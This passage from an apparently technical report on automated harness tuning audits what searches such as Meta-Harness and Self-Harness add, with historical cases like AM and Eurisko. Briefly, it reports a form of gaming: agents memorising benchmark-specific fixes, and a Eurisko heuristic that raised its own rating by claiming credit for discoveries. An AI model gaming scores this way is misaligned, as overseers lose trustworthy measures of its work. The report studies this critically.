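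The probability of 0.1 may be far too low, because a language model doesn't guess blindly. If it gets each choice right nine times in ten, it needs about 3.5 tries on average to get them all right in a single try. To expect one success in 60 tries, it needs a probability of about 0.71 per choice without partial credit, but only 0.2 with it.

The model's high probabilities come largely from the code and text it learned from. Hu and colleagues cite the expertise of language models as a reason to search in code, and Lee and colleagues observe that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms where a cruder search would produce brittle, hard-coded solutions. Searching open code is feasible only because of this prior knowledge. But it helps most with components that resemble published ones, such as Candidate B, which a good model can write in one attempt. For a component that resembles nothing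 in the training text, the probabilities will be lower, and the search depends much more on partial credit.

### When partial steps don't score

The figure of 120 assumes that every correct step raises the score by enough for the tuner to detect. The deletion check shows how this assumption can fail. Finding the supporting passage changes nothing on its own, and deleting it makes the answers worse. Only the final comparison between the two replies could help, and even the complete check lowered accuracy. A tuner that keeps only improvements would therefore discard every step on the way.

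Noise causes a separate problem. Suppose a finished component is worth five points, as the reworded query was on held-out questions, and each of its 12 steps contributes equally, or about 0.4 points. For a harness that gets around half the questions right, the tuner would need to run the old and new versions on more than 100,000 questions each to clearly distinguish a gain that small from chance, and Ursekar and colleagues had 50.

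Some problems do give partial credit. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 strategies for choosing which earlier program to improve next. They call these strategies harnesses, but this report uses the word differently. They tested them on three mathematical problems, including packing circles into a given shape, where a slightly better solution gets a slightly better score. Across 12 model-problem pairs and more than 3.1 million model calls, early progress predicted the final result well enough that they could stop weak runs early and use the budget for stronger ones. Part of that correlation is automatic, since the best score in a run can never fall. Harness benchmarks often give only a pass or a fail for each task, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to them.

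HarnessX rejects any candidate that fails a task the system had previously solved. This protects against regressions, but it also rejects an unfinished component that breaks one task, even if the finished version would fix ten. The Darwin Agent Team acknowledges that large structural changes, such as splitting one agent into several, rarely result from repairing individual failures. In one run on ALFWorld, the search spent rounds 4 to 7 mostly editing prompts and gained less than 1% per round. Its one structural change in those rounds fixed one of the seven tasks it was supposed to fix.

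The team softened the rule by adding a version of the system that keeps several harnesses at once. A change that helps some tasks and hurts others can then start a new variant, and the system sends each task to the variant that has done best on similar ones. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a single harness never got above its starting score of 73.8%, while the version with variants reached 87.4%. Both scores come from the tasks used in the search.

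Hu and colleagues' archive keeps working designs whatever they score, which is another way to avoid the need for immediate credit. The three ideas that later merged into the best agent on their grid puzzles had not performed well when they first appeared, so a greedy search would have lost them. But after the archive stores weak designs, the proposer still needs a way to tell which ones deserve more work. Execution traces can help, because they may show that a component worked correctly even though the final answer was wrong. When Lee and colleagues withheld the traces and provided only code and scores, the candidates' median accuracy fell from 50.0% to 34.6%.

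### Fodor's argument against learning new concepts

Philosophers and psychologists had argued about a very similar limit in people long before anyone tuned a harness. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed that nobody can learn a concept that goes beyond what they could already represent. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept from experience is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and then test the hypothesis.
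2. Suppose a child learns that an unfamiliar word, "zib", applies to red squares. The child must at some point have considered the hypothesis that zibs are red squares.
3. To consider it, the child must already have been able to think of something as a red square.
4. So the child has learned which thought goes with the word, but has not gained the ability to think anything new.

On this view, complex concepts are combinations of simpler ones, and the simplest can't be learned. Fodor accepted that these must therefore be innate, and that experience at most triggers them.

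A harness tuner certainly learns by testing hypotheses, though psychologists can dispute whether children do. Each candidate is a hypothesis about what will score well, written in a language the proposer already had, so Fodor's conclusion holds for the tuner. What the conclusion rules out depends entirely on what that language can express. A closed menu is a severe limit, because the search can never get outside its 625 designs. With open code, the search can use anything Python can express, which includes every computable procedure, so the conclusion still holds but excludes nothing that anyone wanted from a harness.

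A sceptic who uses Fodor's argument against open code has to make the weaker claim that the proposer can't reach certain programs in practice. The main replies to Fodor are more useful for assessing this claim than for answering his original question.

### Carey's bootstrapping

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey gave the best-known reply in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), with counting as her main example. Young children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. Over many months they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three", using an early ability to keep track of a few objects at a time. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to a set. From this they conclude that every word in the list names a number one greater than the word before, including words for sets too large to take in at a glance.

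Carey calls this process *bootstrapping*. The memorised list acts as a placeholder whose items have an order before they have any meaning. According to her, the child ends up with a concept of whole numbers that neither the list nor the early ability to track objects could express.

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected to an earlier version of this account in 2006. When a child has learned only the first few number words, the child's evidence fits ordinary counting and a system in which the numbers start again after some limit equally well. To settle on ordinary counting, the child must already be able to represent the idea that each number has a new successor, and must favour it. That is close to the idea that bootstrapping was supposed to explain.

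The objection seems right about expressive power. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model that learned to count in stages similar to a child's. It searched over programs made from simple operations on sets, with recursion (a procedure's ability to call itself) supplied from the start, so the final concept was expressible before learning began. But Carey explains well how a learner can come to use an idea that was previously out of reach, by holding on to an empty structure until other knowledge fills it.

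A proposer could do something comparable by writing a function's name and interface, leaving the body unfinished, and completing it when later traces show what belongs there. Hu and colleagues' proposer describes each new design before writing the code, but the similarity is superficial because it writes the description in language it can already use and implements the design in the same round, leaving no unfinished structure to fill in later.

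### Library learning

Programs can also make their own units. In *library learning*, a system finds a pattern that recurs in the programs that solved earlier tasks, names it and adds it to the list of parts, so that it can use the pattern as a single step. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is the standard example. It alternates between solving tasks with its current library and reorganising the solutions to extract new units, keeping those that make the solutions shorter overall. It also trains a neural network to predict which units a new task will need.

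On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a function that finds the largest element, used it to build one that finds the $n$th largest, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program could also be written in the starting language, but it would be so long that the search would never have found it.

The 12-choice example shows why this works. Suppose the component repeats the same four-choice unit three times, and each choice has ten equally likely options. Without a library or partial credit, the search needs $10^{12}$ tries. If the unit solves an easier task on its own, the search finds it after about $10^4$ tries and adds it to the library as an eleventh option. The component then needs only three choices, which take $11^3 = 1{,}331$ tries, for a total of about 11,300. Each added unit makes every choice slightly harder, so DreamCoder keeps only units useful enough to justify the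 longer list.

Library learning is consistent with Fodor's point about expressive power, since anyone can expand a named unit back into the original parts. But that limit matters little, because naming a unit can turn a hopeless search into an easy one. A search could also produce the sixth option for its own menu this way, provided the unit is useful somewhere before the final component exists. DreamCoder's tasks ranged from easy to difficult, but a harness tuner that works on one demanding benchmark may have no easier task on which the unit would raise the score.

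AgentSquare does a simple form of this, since every module it writes becomes available for later combinations. But it adds whole modules and doesn't look for patterns that recur across successful designs. *A^2Flow* (2025) builds on AFlow, and its title mentions "self-adaptive abstraction operators", which suggests a move from a fixed list of operators towards one the system forms itself.

A unit formed in this way can meet two of the three conditions for a new primitive, because it does a job of its own and other designs can reuse it. It may still fail the third condition, that it match no known component. In one experiment, DreamCoder started from a handful of basic operations like those in the 1959 Lisp programming language and arrived at `map` and `fold`, two standard ways of processing a list that programmers had already used for decades.

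## Reading the changes that harness tuning makes

DreamCoder rediscovered `map` and `fold`, which a programmer can recognise by reading its library but could not have learned from its scores. Judging whether a tuned harness contains new ideas likewise requires reading its code. This is usually feasible, since the winning harnesses that Lee and colleagues describe are roughly 100 to 1,000 lines long.

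### How to audit a tuned harness

1. Compare the tuned harness line by line with the one the search started from.
2. List every change separately, including changes to prompts and settings.
3. Find the closest precedent for each change. Look first in the starting code and the proposer's instructions, then in published harnesses. Grade the change on the five-step scale, which runs from an adjusted parameter (1) to a new way of describing the problem (5).
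4. Run an ablation of each change.
5. Test the harness on held-out tasks.

Skipping the comparison with the starting code can change the grade. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had models rewrite the harness that they themselves run in. One of the models, MiniMax M2.5, tended to get stuck in long runs of tool calls. Its tuned harness steps in after 50 tool messages and tells the model to stop repeating itself, summarise what it knows and take the smallest remaining step. Someone who saw only the tuned harness would probably grade this at step 2, as a known component that the search had added. But the starting harness already contained the setting, switched off:

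```python
# before the search
{"enabled": False, "max_total_tool_messages": None, "instruction": None}

# after the search (message shortened)
{"enabled": True, "max_total_tool_messages": 50,
 "instruction": "You appear to be stuck in a tool loop. ..."}
```

People had designed the mechanism. The search switched it on, picked the number 50 and wrote the message, so this is a step 1 change. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, nevertheless lists "tailored loop breakers" among the things models "invent" in Self-Harness.

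### What the winning Meta-Harness programs do

Meta-Harness, built by Lee and colleagues, is a good subject for a full audit because its proposer is allowed to rewrite the entire harness. They ran it on text classification, olympiad mathematics and command-line tasks, and describe the winning programs in some detail.

In the classification experiment, a fixed model (GPT-OSS-120B) receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness controls what is stored and what the model sees later. Across three datasets, the model predicts the criminal charge that fits a case description (215 possible charges), the disease that fits a list of symptoms (22 diseases), and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule (180 classes). After 20 rounds and 40 candidates, the selected harness got 48.6% right on the test sets. The best hand-designed harness, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which has the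 model reflect on its experience and build up a memory from it, got 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. Most of the gain over ACE came from the criminal charges, where the tuned harness got 45% right and ACE got 29%. On the chemistry dataset, the tuned harness did slightly worse than ACE.

The winning program calls the model once, with a long prompt in three parts. The prompt first lists all the valid labels. Then, for each label, it gives the stored example most similar to the current question. Finally, it gives pairs of examples that are very similar but have different labels, to show the model what separates, say, theft from robbery. The program measures similarity with TF-IDF, an old formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

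None of the three parts is a new primitive. Classification prompts commonly list the allowed answers and include retrieved similar examples. The contrasting pairs are more interesting, but they have a precedent in Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, in which he taught a program using "near misses", examples that just fail to belong to a category. Choosing the pairs from examples close to each new question uses retrieval for a somewhat different purpose, so step 3 is defensible, though a strict judge would say step 2.

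Lee and colleagues don't report an ablation of these parts, but they list test scores for eight variants from the same search. The three variants with contrasting pairs average between 47.5% and 48.6%. The other five, whose names suggest that they work differently, average between 40.1% and 44.9%, so the pairs probably matter. The label list and the one-example-per-label section look less important, because a variant described only as "relevance + contrastive" scored 48.2%. This comparison is only a rough substitute for removing one part at a time, because the variants also differ in other ways, including prompt length.

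One of the eight has a better claim to originality than the winner. It first retrieves the five most similar examples and has the model make a draft prediction. Then it uses the draft to search the memory again for five examples with the same label and five counterexamples with different labels, and has the model keep or revise its answer. RARR, a 2022 system, already checked drafts by looking up sources for a model's statements and revising the ones the sources contradicted. Searching for labelled examples that may contradict the draft goes a little further, and step 3 seems right. But this variant averaged only 40.1%, slightly below putting all the examples in the prompt (40.8%). Its advantage is that it needs very little context.

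For mathematics, the harness retrieves solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000 and shows a few to the model. The search produced 109 candidates in 40 rounds. The winning candidate uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and has a separate retrieval procedure for each. For combinatorics, it fetches 20 problems with BM25 (a standard keyword-ranking formula), removes near-duplicates until 8 are left, reorders them by similarity and difficulty, and keeps 3. For geometry, it takes two plain BM25 matches and one hard reference problem. For number theory, it gives a small bonus to solutions that state their technique early. This program is a very clear case of recombination, because the proposer assembled it by merging two earlier lines of candidates, one with a good geometry procedure and the other with a good combinatorics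 procedure.

On 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the harness raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, the 4.7-point gain that Lee and colleagues highlight. They call all five models held-out, although they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. The average gain on the other four works out to about 5.1 points, so including GPT-OSS-20B did not inflate the average gain.

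The comparison with no retrieval favours the tuned harness, though. Plain BM25 already gains 3.4 points, so the search's additions to it contribute only 1.3 more. Retrieving five problems with a separate embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, gains 4.0 points. The tuned harness beats that by 0.7 points, or between one and two problems in 200. However, it helped all five models, while the embedding method made two of them slightly worse.

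The command-line experiment used TerminalBench-2, and one of its two starting points was a hand-built harness called Terminus-KIRA. The tuned harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It keeps Terminus-KIRA's tool calls, output length limit and completion checklist, and adds about 80 lines of code. Before the model's first turn, the new code runs one shell command that collects the working directory, the files in `/app`, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It then puts this information in the prompt, which saves the two to four turns the model would otherwise spend gathering it.

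The snapshot is a sensible addition at step 2. For decades, software installers have checked a machine for compilers and libraries before starting work. Claude Code, the proposer in this search, also includes the working directory and operating system in its own prompt. The snapshot is a general mechanism, but its use of `/app` is fitted to the benchmark, because TerminalBench tasks tend to keep their files there.

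The main change is a single component, so comparing the tuned harness with Terminus-KIRA serves as the ablation. The difference is 3.9 points with Haiku and 1.7 points with Opus, and the Opus difference equals about one and a half of the 89 tasks. The comparison is uncertain because Lee and colleagues took Terminus-KIRA's scores from the public leaderboard instead of rerunning it alongside their own harness. Terminus-KIRA starts at 64.4% in the search log, but the leaderboard lists it at 74.7% with Opus.

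| Component | Closest precedent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of valid labels | Ordinary classification prompts | 2 |
| One similar example per label | Retrieval of examples | 2 |
| Similar examples with different labels | Winston's near misses | 2 or 3 |
| Retrieval for and against a draft answer | RARR's check of a draft against sources | 3 |
| Sorting maths problems by keyword | Routing by topic | 2 |
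| Reordering by difficulty or early statement of technique | Reranking of search results | 2 |
| Number of problems fetched and kept | The same settings in any retrieval system | 1 |
| Snapshot of the machine | Installers that probe the machine | 2 |

The log of the command-line search is more impressive than the code the search produced. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself, and both did worse than the starting harness. In the third round, the proposer noted that the two candidates shared only the prompt change, attributed the worse results to it, and tested the fixes alone. After three more failures, it concluded that changing the completion logic was too risky and that it should only add information, which led to the snapshot.

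A competent engineer would isolate a cause the same way, but the evidence was weaker than the proposer's explanations implied. The scores for the starting harness and the first three candidates (64.4%, 58.9%, 57.8% and 63.3%) correspond to 58, 53, 52 and 57 passes out of 90 attempts. Such totals can easily vary by four or five passes by chance, so some of the failures that the proposer explained may have been noise.

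### What other searches changed

Most tuners start with the prompt. Ursekar and colleagues let their coding agents change any part of the target agent, but over 105 runs the agents reworded prompts far more often than they changed the architecture. In runs on tasks that involve tools, the best version usually appeared in the first half. Giving the coding agents a "cookbook" of known optimisation patterns improved the best results, but results also varied more and sometimes collapsed. Instructions that discouraged complicated new tools led to smaller but steadier gains.

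In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar order of events when they ran Agentic Harness Engineering. This tuning method had done well on TerminalBench-2 in its developers' own tests. The proposer first added advice to the prompt, such as producing the required files early and copying fragile data before touching it. When the advice stopped helping, the proposer wrote code to enforce it. The code reminded the model when it was running out of turns, cut oversized tool outputs, and stopped the model from finishing while a required file was missing. All of these are step 2 changes.

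The edits in Self-Harness are smaller still. The starting harness included an instruction not to "blindly retry the same action" after an error. With Qwen3.5, the search made this rule more explicit by forbidding the model from running the same command with the same parameters. Another edit detects tool errors and prompts the model to create any missing file immediately. It addresses a specific failure in which Qwen3.5 wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. But Zhang and colleagues told the proposer to keep each edit minimal and limited it to declared settings in one file, so the small size of the changes is weak evidence of what the models would have done with more freedom.

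The four mechanisms in SoL-Pi, the search for a cheaper coding harness, are more substantial. Liu and colleagues based the search on the cycle used in autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In that cycle, an agent proposes a change, implements it, runs a fixed experiment and then keeps, revises or drops the change. They added a separate reviewer that checks each implementation before the experiment, and ran many such searches independently.

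Their simplest mechanism, Action Fusion, lets the model edit a file and run a test in one request instead of two. ObservationPack replaces bulky old outputs with excerpts, much like an operating system moving unused memory to disk. Both are at step 2. The other two combine known parts to do a new job. In one of them, a cheaper model extracts the important lines from a long test log. Ordinary code then checks that every quotation is exact and uses the full log if the check fails.

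The other decides when to shorten the conversation. Shortening makes every later request cheaper, but it also invalidates the provider's *cache*, the stored copy of the earlier text that the provider charges less to reuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shortening removes 60,000 tokens from each later request and leaves 20,000, and that writing a token to the cache costs 12 times as much as reading one. Rewriting the remaining text then costs an extra

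$$20{,}000 \times (12 - 1) = 220{,}000$$

token-reads. With ten requests left, shortening saves 600,000 token-reads and is worth doing. With three left, it saves only 180,000 and isn't. The harness makes this comparison whenever the model completes a step of its plan, and it estimates the remaining requests from the number of unfinished steps. Step 3 is the right grade. Engineers have weighed one-off costs against later savings forever, but using the agent's own plan as the forecast is a clever connection.

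The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, goes further than any of these systems because it rewrites the code of the coding agent that makes the rewrites. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* credits it and a related system together with inventing editing tools anchored to particular lines and a review stage for proposed changes. The setup is unusual, but both components are at step 2 because they have clear precedents. SWE-agent, a hand-built harness from 2024, already had a command for replacing a range of numbered lines, and programmers have long reviewed each other's changes.

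### General mechanisms or fitted answers

Some changes are obviously fitted to a task. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues let an agent revise its harness separately for each Terminal-Bench task. For a task about compiling software, the agent added an instruction to install version 8.16.1 of a particular program. For a task about counting tokens in a dataset, it wrote facts about that dataset into the prompt. They found that in most edits of this sort, the agent had memorised a fix instead of extracting a strategy.

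The advice and checks that Agentic Harness Engineering added are harder to classify because they look general. Producing files early and confirming that they exist should help with almost any job. To test whether it did, Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average score of three models on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With 34 tasks and two runs, a single attempt changes a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain, but a large one is unlikely.

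They also compared tuning with spending the same budget on repeated attempts. Without access to the benchmark's tests, making five independent attempts and having the model choose the best raised the average over the full benchmark from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness tuning ended at 67.4%. Evaluators should therefore compare a tuned harness with several attempts using the old harness, not just with a single attempt.

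Developers of newer methods have run similar tests, with mixed results. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tuned a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark in each of three fields, then ran it unchanged on other benchmarks. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Oriented Harness*, gave Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering 251 to 300 tuning tasks on each of three benchmarks and tested the resulting harnesses on separate tasks.

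| Tests by | Tuned on | Tested on | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues (Agentic Harness Engineering) | 45 Terminal-Bench tasks | 34 other Terminal-Bench tasks | 0.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | +1.8 |
| Xia and colleagues | 120 legal tasks | 40 other legal tasks | +2.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | 120 legal tasks | Three benchmarks of office work | +3.5 to +4.7 |
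| Xia and colleagues | 61 engineering design tasks | Another engineering benchmark | +4.3 |
| Li and colleagues (Meta-Harness) | 251 to 300 tasks per benchmark | Other tasks from the same benchmark | +2.3 to +4.1 |
| Li and colleagues (Agentic Harness Engineering) | 251 to 300 tasks per benchmark | Other tasks from the same benchmark | +2.6 to +13.0 |

On the tasks used for tuning, Xia and colleagues gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench, 4.9 on engineering design and 1.1 on legal work. So a good part of the improvement survived, and on legal work the gain was larger on the unseen tasks. They got there by making the search more cautious. A critic reads each change before testing and rejects it if it mentions task names, answers or other details of the benchmark, which automates part of an audit. They also measure how much the starting harness's score varies between identical runs, call that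 amount $\delta$, and accept a candidate $H'$ only if

$$\hat S(H') \ge S^* - \delta$$

where $\hat S(H')$ is the candidate's measured score and $S^*$ is the best score so far. If the best score is 70 and $\delta$ is 2, a candidate with 67 is out. Without a fixed floor, the search could drift downhill through a series of losses that each look like noise. When the score does rise by more than $\delta$, the permitted increase in running cost depends on the size of the gain. Parts of the harness that go several rounds without contributing a gain become candidates for deletion.

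Xia and colleagues report that earlier methods, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, kept little of their gains on unfamiliar office-work benchmarks, and that several scored below the starting harness. Xia and colleagues have a competing method, as do Li and colleagues, who nonetheless found gains for both Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering. The number of tuning tasks may explain why Agentic Harness Engineering helped in Li and colleagues' tests but not in those of Wang and colleagues. A proposer that reads failures on 300 tasks is more likely to find recurring problems than one that reads failures on 45. The models and benchmarks also differed, so this is only a guess.

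Zhang and colleagues report the largest held-out gains. Self-Harness raised three models' scores on three benchmarks, with gains of 1.5 to 36.7 points on the held-out tasks. The proposer had no access to these tasks, but the search rejected any edit that lowered the score on them, which favours lucky results. Suppose an edit has no real effect, and chance alone changes the number of held-out passes by −2, 0 or +2, each equally likely. Rejecting the −2 cases leaves an average apparent gain of +1.

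This bias could account for part of the smaller gains, but not for GLM-5's gain on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications. Its held-out score there rose from 41.1% to 77.8% after edits that made the agent retrieve all the relevant records and signal correctly that it had finished. Evidently, an edit near the bottom of the novelty scale can still nearly double the score if the starting harness lacked something basic. This probably also helps explain the contrast with Wang and colleagues. Both teams started from minimal harnesses, but the models in Self-Harness were weaker and seem to have needed more reminders.

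In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues ran the winning classification harness on nine datasets that the search had not used. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% with no examples. The mathematics harness also helped four models that the search had not used. These results are good reasons to think that both harnesses contain general mechanisms. There is no such evidence for the TerminalBench-2 harness, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. A gain can also become a loss when the new tasks are less similar to those used for tuning. Li and colleagues used Meta-Harness to tune a harness on one group of applications, then tested it on 49 tasks with entirely different applications, and it completed fewer tasks than the original harness.

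Tuning can be useful without producing something general. Wang and colleagues also tried ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. They let the agent revise its harness while playing each game. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when the agent could revise only its written notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. It wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times.

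In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of some symbols and couldn't compare them reliably. With notes alone, it had cleared one of six levels when its run ended after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions. Pixel comparison is an old technique, so the tool is a step 2 change, although nobody had told the model that this game required it. Wang and colleagues also let the agents write *hooks*, rules that run automatically when some event occurs, but the agents almost never did. Opus wrote 0.2 per game and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote none.

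Hard failures often persist through any change to the harness. On Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues found a stable group of tasks that no edit fixed, many of which required deep knowledge of a subject. The system in *SIA* (2026) can respond to such failures by training the model, since its feedback agent chooses after each run whether to revise the harness or update the weights. A newer model can also make a harness improvement unnecessary. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment started from a harness called VISTA with its notes disabled, and VISTA's developers report perfect scores on the same 25 games using Claude Opus 5 and the notes alone.

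## Separating the search's contribution from the designer's and the training data's

GPT-5.6 Terra's tool for comparing game symbols pixel by pixel uses an old technique, but that doesn't show where the idea came from in that run. An idea in a tuned harness can come from the people who set up the search, from the proposer model's training data, or from the search itself. Researchers can separate these sources by changing one of them and checking whether the idea still appears. They can change the language the search uses to write its candidates, replace the search with a much simpler one, or remove the idea from the model. A mathematics program from 1976 shows why the language matters.

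### AM and its debt to Lisp

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM to do simple mathematical research without being told what to find. According to his paper *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started with about a hundred very incomplete descriptions of ideas from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It kept a list of small jobs ranked by priority, with reasons for each, such as looking for a generalisation of prime numbers because primes had turned out to be so useful. Within an hour, AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but it couldn't prove anything.

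AM explored numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, an idea that was new even to Lenat. He learned only afterwards that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier. Lenat admitted that most of AM's other concepts were either well known or worthless. For example, one operation tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a third.

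In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a close reading of Lenat's thesis. They found that his general description of AM didn't match his detailed account of it. The general description suggested a simple, uniform procedure that applied general rules, but the details included special-purpose code, rules too vague to reimplement, and rules that seemed tailored to the discoveries they led to. A reader couldn't tell how much of the mathematics AM had found and how much Lenat had put in.

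Lenat had originally credited the heuristics. He and John Seely Brown later gave a different explanation. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argued that AM was really editing short pieces of Lisp, the programming language it was written in, and that Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits to a mathematical function often produce another meaningful one. The test for whether two lists are equal is a good example. Here it is in Python:

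```python
def equal(a, b):
    if not a or not b:
        return a == b
    return a[0] == b[0] and equal(a[1:], b[1:])
```

The function compares the first items of two lists and then repeats the test on the rest. If an edit deletes `a[0] == b[0] and`, the function ignores what the items are and returns true whenever the lists have the same length. Lists of the same length have a number in common, so this one deletion takes the program most of the way from sets to counting. In a language that compared lists differently, perhaps no single edit would do this. John McCarthy based his design of Lisp on the mathematics of functions, so he deserves some of the credit for AM's arithmetic.

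A harness search also has a representation, which can hide the designers' contribution in the same way. The deletion check from step 4 of the novelty scale is only a few lines long because it calls `best_support`, which finds the passage that best supports a reply. If the designers supplied that function, the proposer only had to remove the passage and prompt the model again, but if the proposer wrote it, most of the check is the proposer's work. A judge can test how much the designers contributed by rerunning the search without the helper function, or with an interface that divides the harness differently. If the idea appears only under the original interface, the interface's designers supplied a good part of it.

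### Eurisko and the division of credit

Lenat and Brown report that AM's main limitation seemed to be that it couldn't discover strong heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that it could edit like any others. This worked badly at first because each heuristic was a long block of Lisp code, and small changes nearly always made it useless. Lenat then designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of named slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. After that, small edits usually produced meaningful variants, as they had in AM.

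In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded from this work that discovery programs need a close match between the form of their descriptions and what they mean. In AM that match was a lucky accident, but in Eurisko Lenat had to build it. The heuristics also contained human knowledge. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called them "compiled hindsight", and people had supplied the hindsight in the ones Eurisko started with.

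Eurisko's best-known result came from a war game. In 1981, Lenat entered a national tournament of Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget and a long set of rules. Eurisko had simulated many battles and revised its designs after them. Its fleet consisted mainly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. The fleet won, although experienced players had thought it ridiculous. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again the next year with a new design. Eurisko also produced the patented chip design that Boden counts as new in history.

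People still dispute how much of this was Lenat's doing. He worked with the program between its runs, throwing out bad designs and steering it towards promising ones. He credited the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and thought neither could have won alone. Sceptics suspect his share was larger, and because he didn't release the code, outsiders couldn't check for decades. Eurisko could also misassign credit among its heuristics. Lenat described one that earned a high rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics responsible for each valuable discovery.

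A percentage like Lenat's is a guess, but someone running a harness search today can record what people did. The record should include runs they stopped or discarded, changes they made to the proposer's instructions after a disappointing result, and their choice of which winning harness to publish. That choice belongs in the record because a person who picks the interesting design out of twenty has taken part in the search.

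### Random search in neural networks

Before automated harness tuning, many researchers worked on *neural architecture search*, in which a program looks for a good arrangement of a neural network's layers and connections. Some of these searches trained thousands of networks. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared leading methods with random search over the same sets of possible networks. A version of random search did at least as well as the leading methods on a standard language-modelling benchmark, and came close on image classification. Random choice involves no insight, so most of the credit belonged to the people who had defined sets in which decent networks were common.

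AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, removed much of that help. It started from empty programs and built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers and multiplying vectors. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) lists gradient descent among the fundamentals that AutoML-Zero rediscovered. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, is the basis of modern machine learning. The search also arrived at small neural networks and at known techniques such as averaging a model's weights over time. Random search could solve the easiest tasks, but it fell further behind AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search as the tasks got harder.

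The two results are consistent, since a sophisticated search can add little to a space that people have already filled with good designs, but selection contributes a lot when most programs in the space are useless. AutoML-Zero is also an unusually clear case of an idea that is new to the system, because it used no language model and had never processed a description of gradient descent. Its designers still helped by choosing the operations and dividing every program into separate parts for setup, prediction and learning from each example.

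Better numerical settings can also be mistaken for a better idea. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer's *MadEvolve*, a system that improves algorithms for analysing cosmological data, tunes each candidate's numerical parameters before scoring it, so that a good structure doesn't lose because of badly chosen numbers. If researchers also tune the numbers in the human-written starting program, retuning alone is less likely to explain a candidate's lead over it.

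### Plain sampling against code evolution

Random characters almost never form a working program, so random search isn't a sensible baseline for open code. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) instead uses two baselines that sample programs from the language model. The simpler one prompts the model for a program many times, independently, and keeps the program that scores best. The other generates a batch of programs, adds three randomly chosen working programs and their scores to the prompt for the next batch, and repeats. Neither baseline favours better programs as starting points for new ones.

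They compared these with *code evolution*, methods in which a model repeatedly modifies programs chosen from an archive. The systems included Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, which has dozens of settings and several mechanisms for keeping its programs varied, and AIDE, which specialises in machine-learning competitions.

| Problems | Compared with | Independent samples matched or won | Batches matched or won |
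| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation tasks | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, and the team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings to make it more competitive, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and a second run might have changed a few of the results. Independent sampling did worst in the machine-learning competitions. First attempts there almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both baselines. Feedback evidently matters in that setting, even if elaborate selection doesn't.

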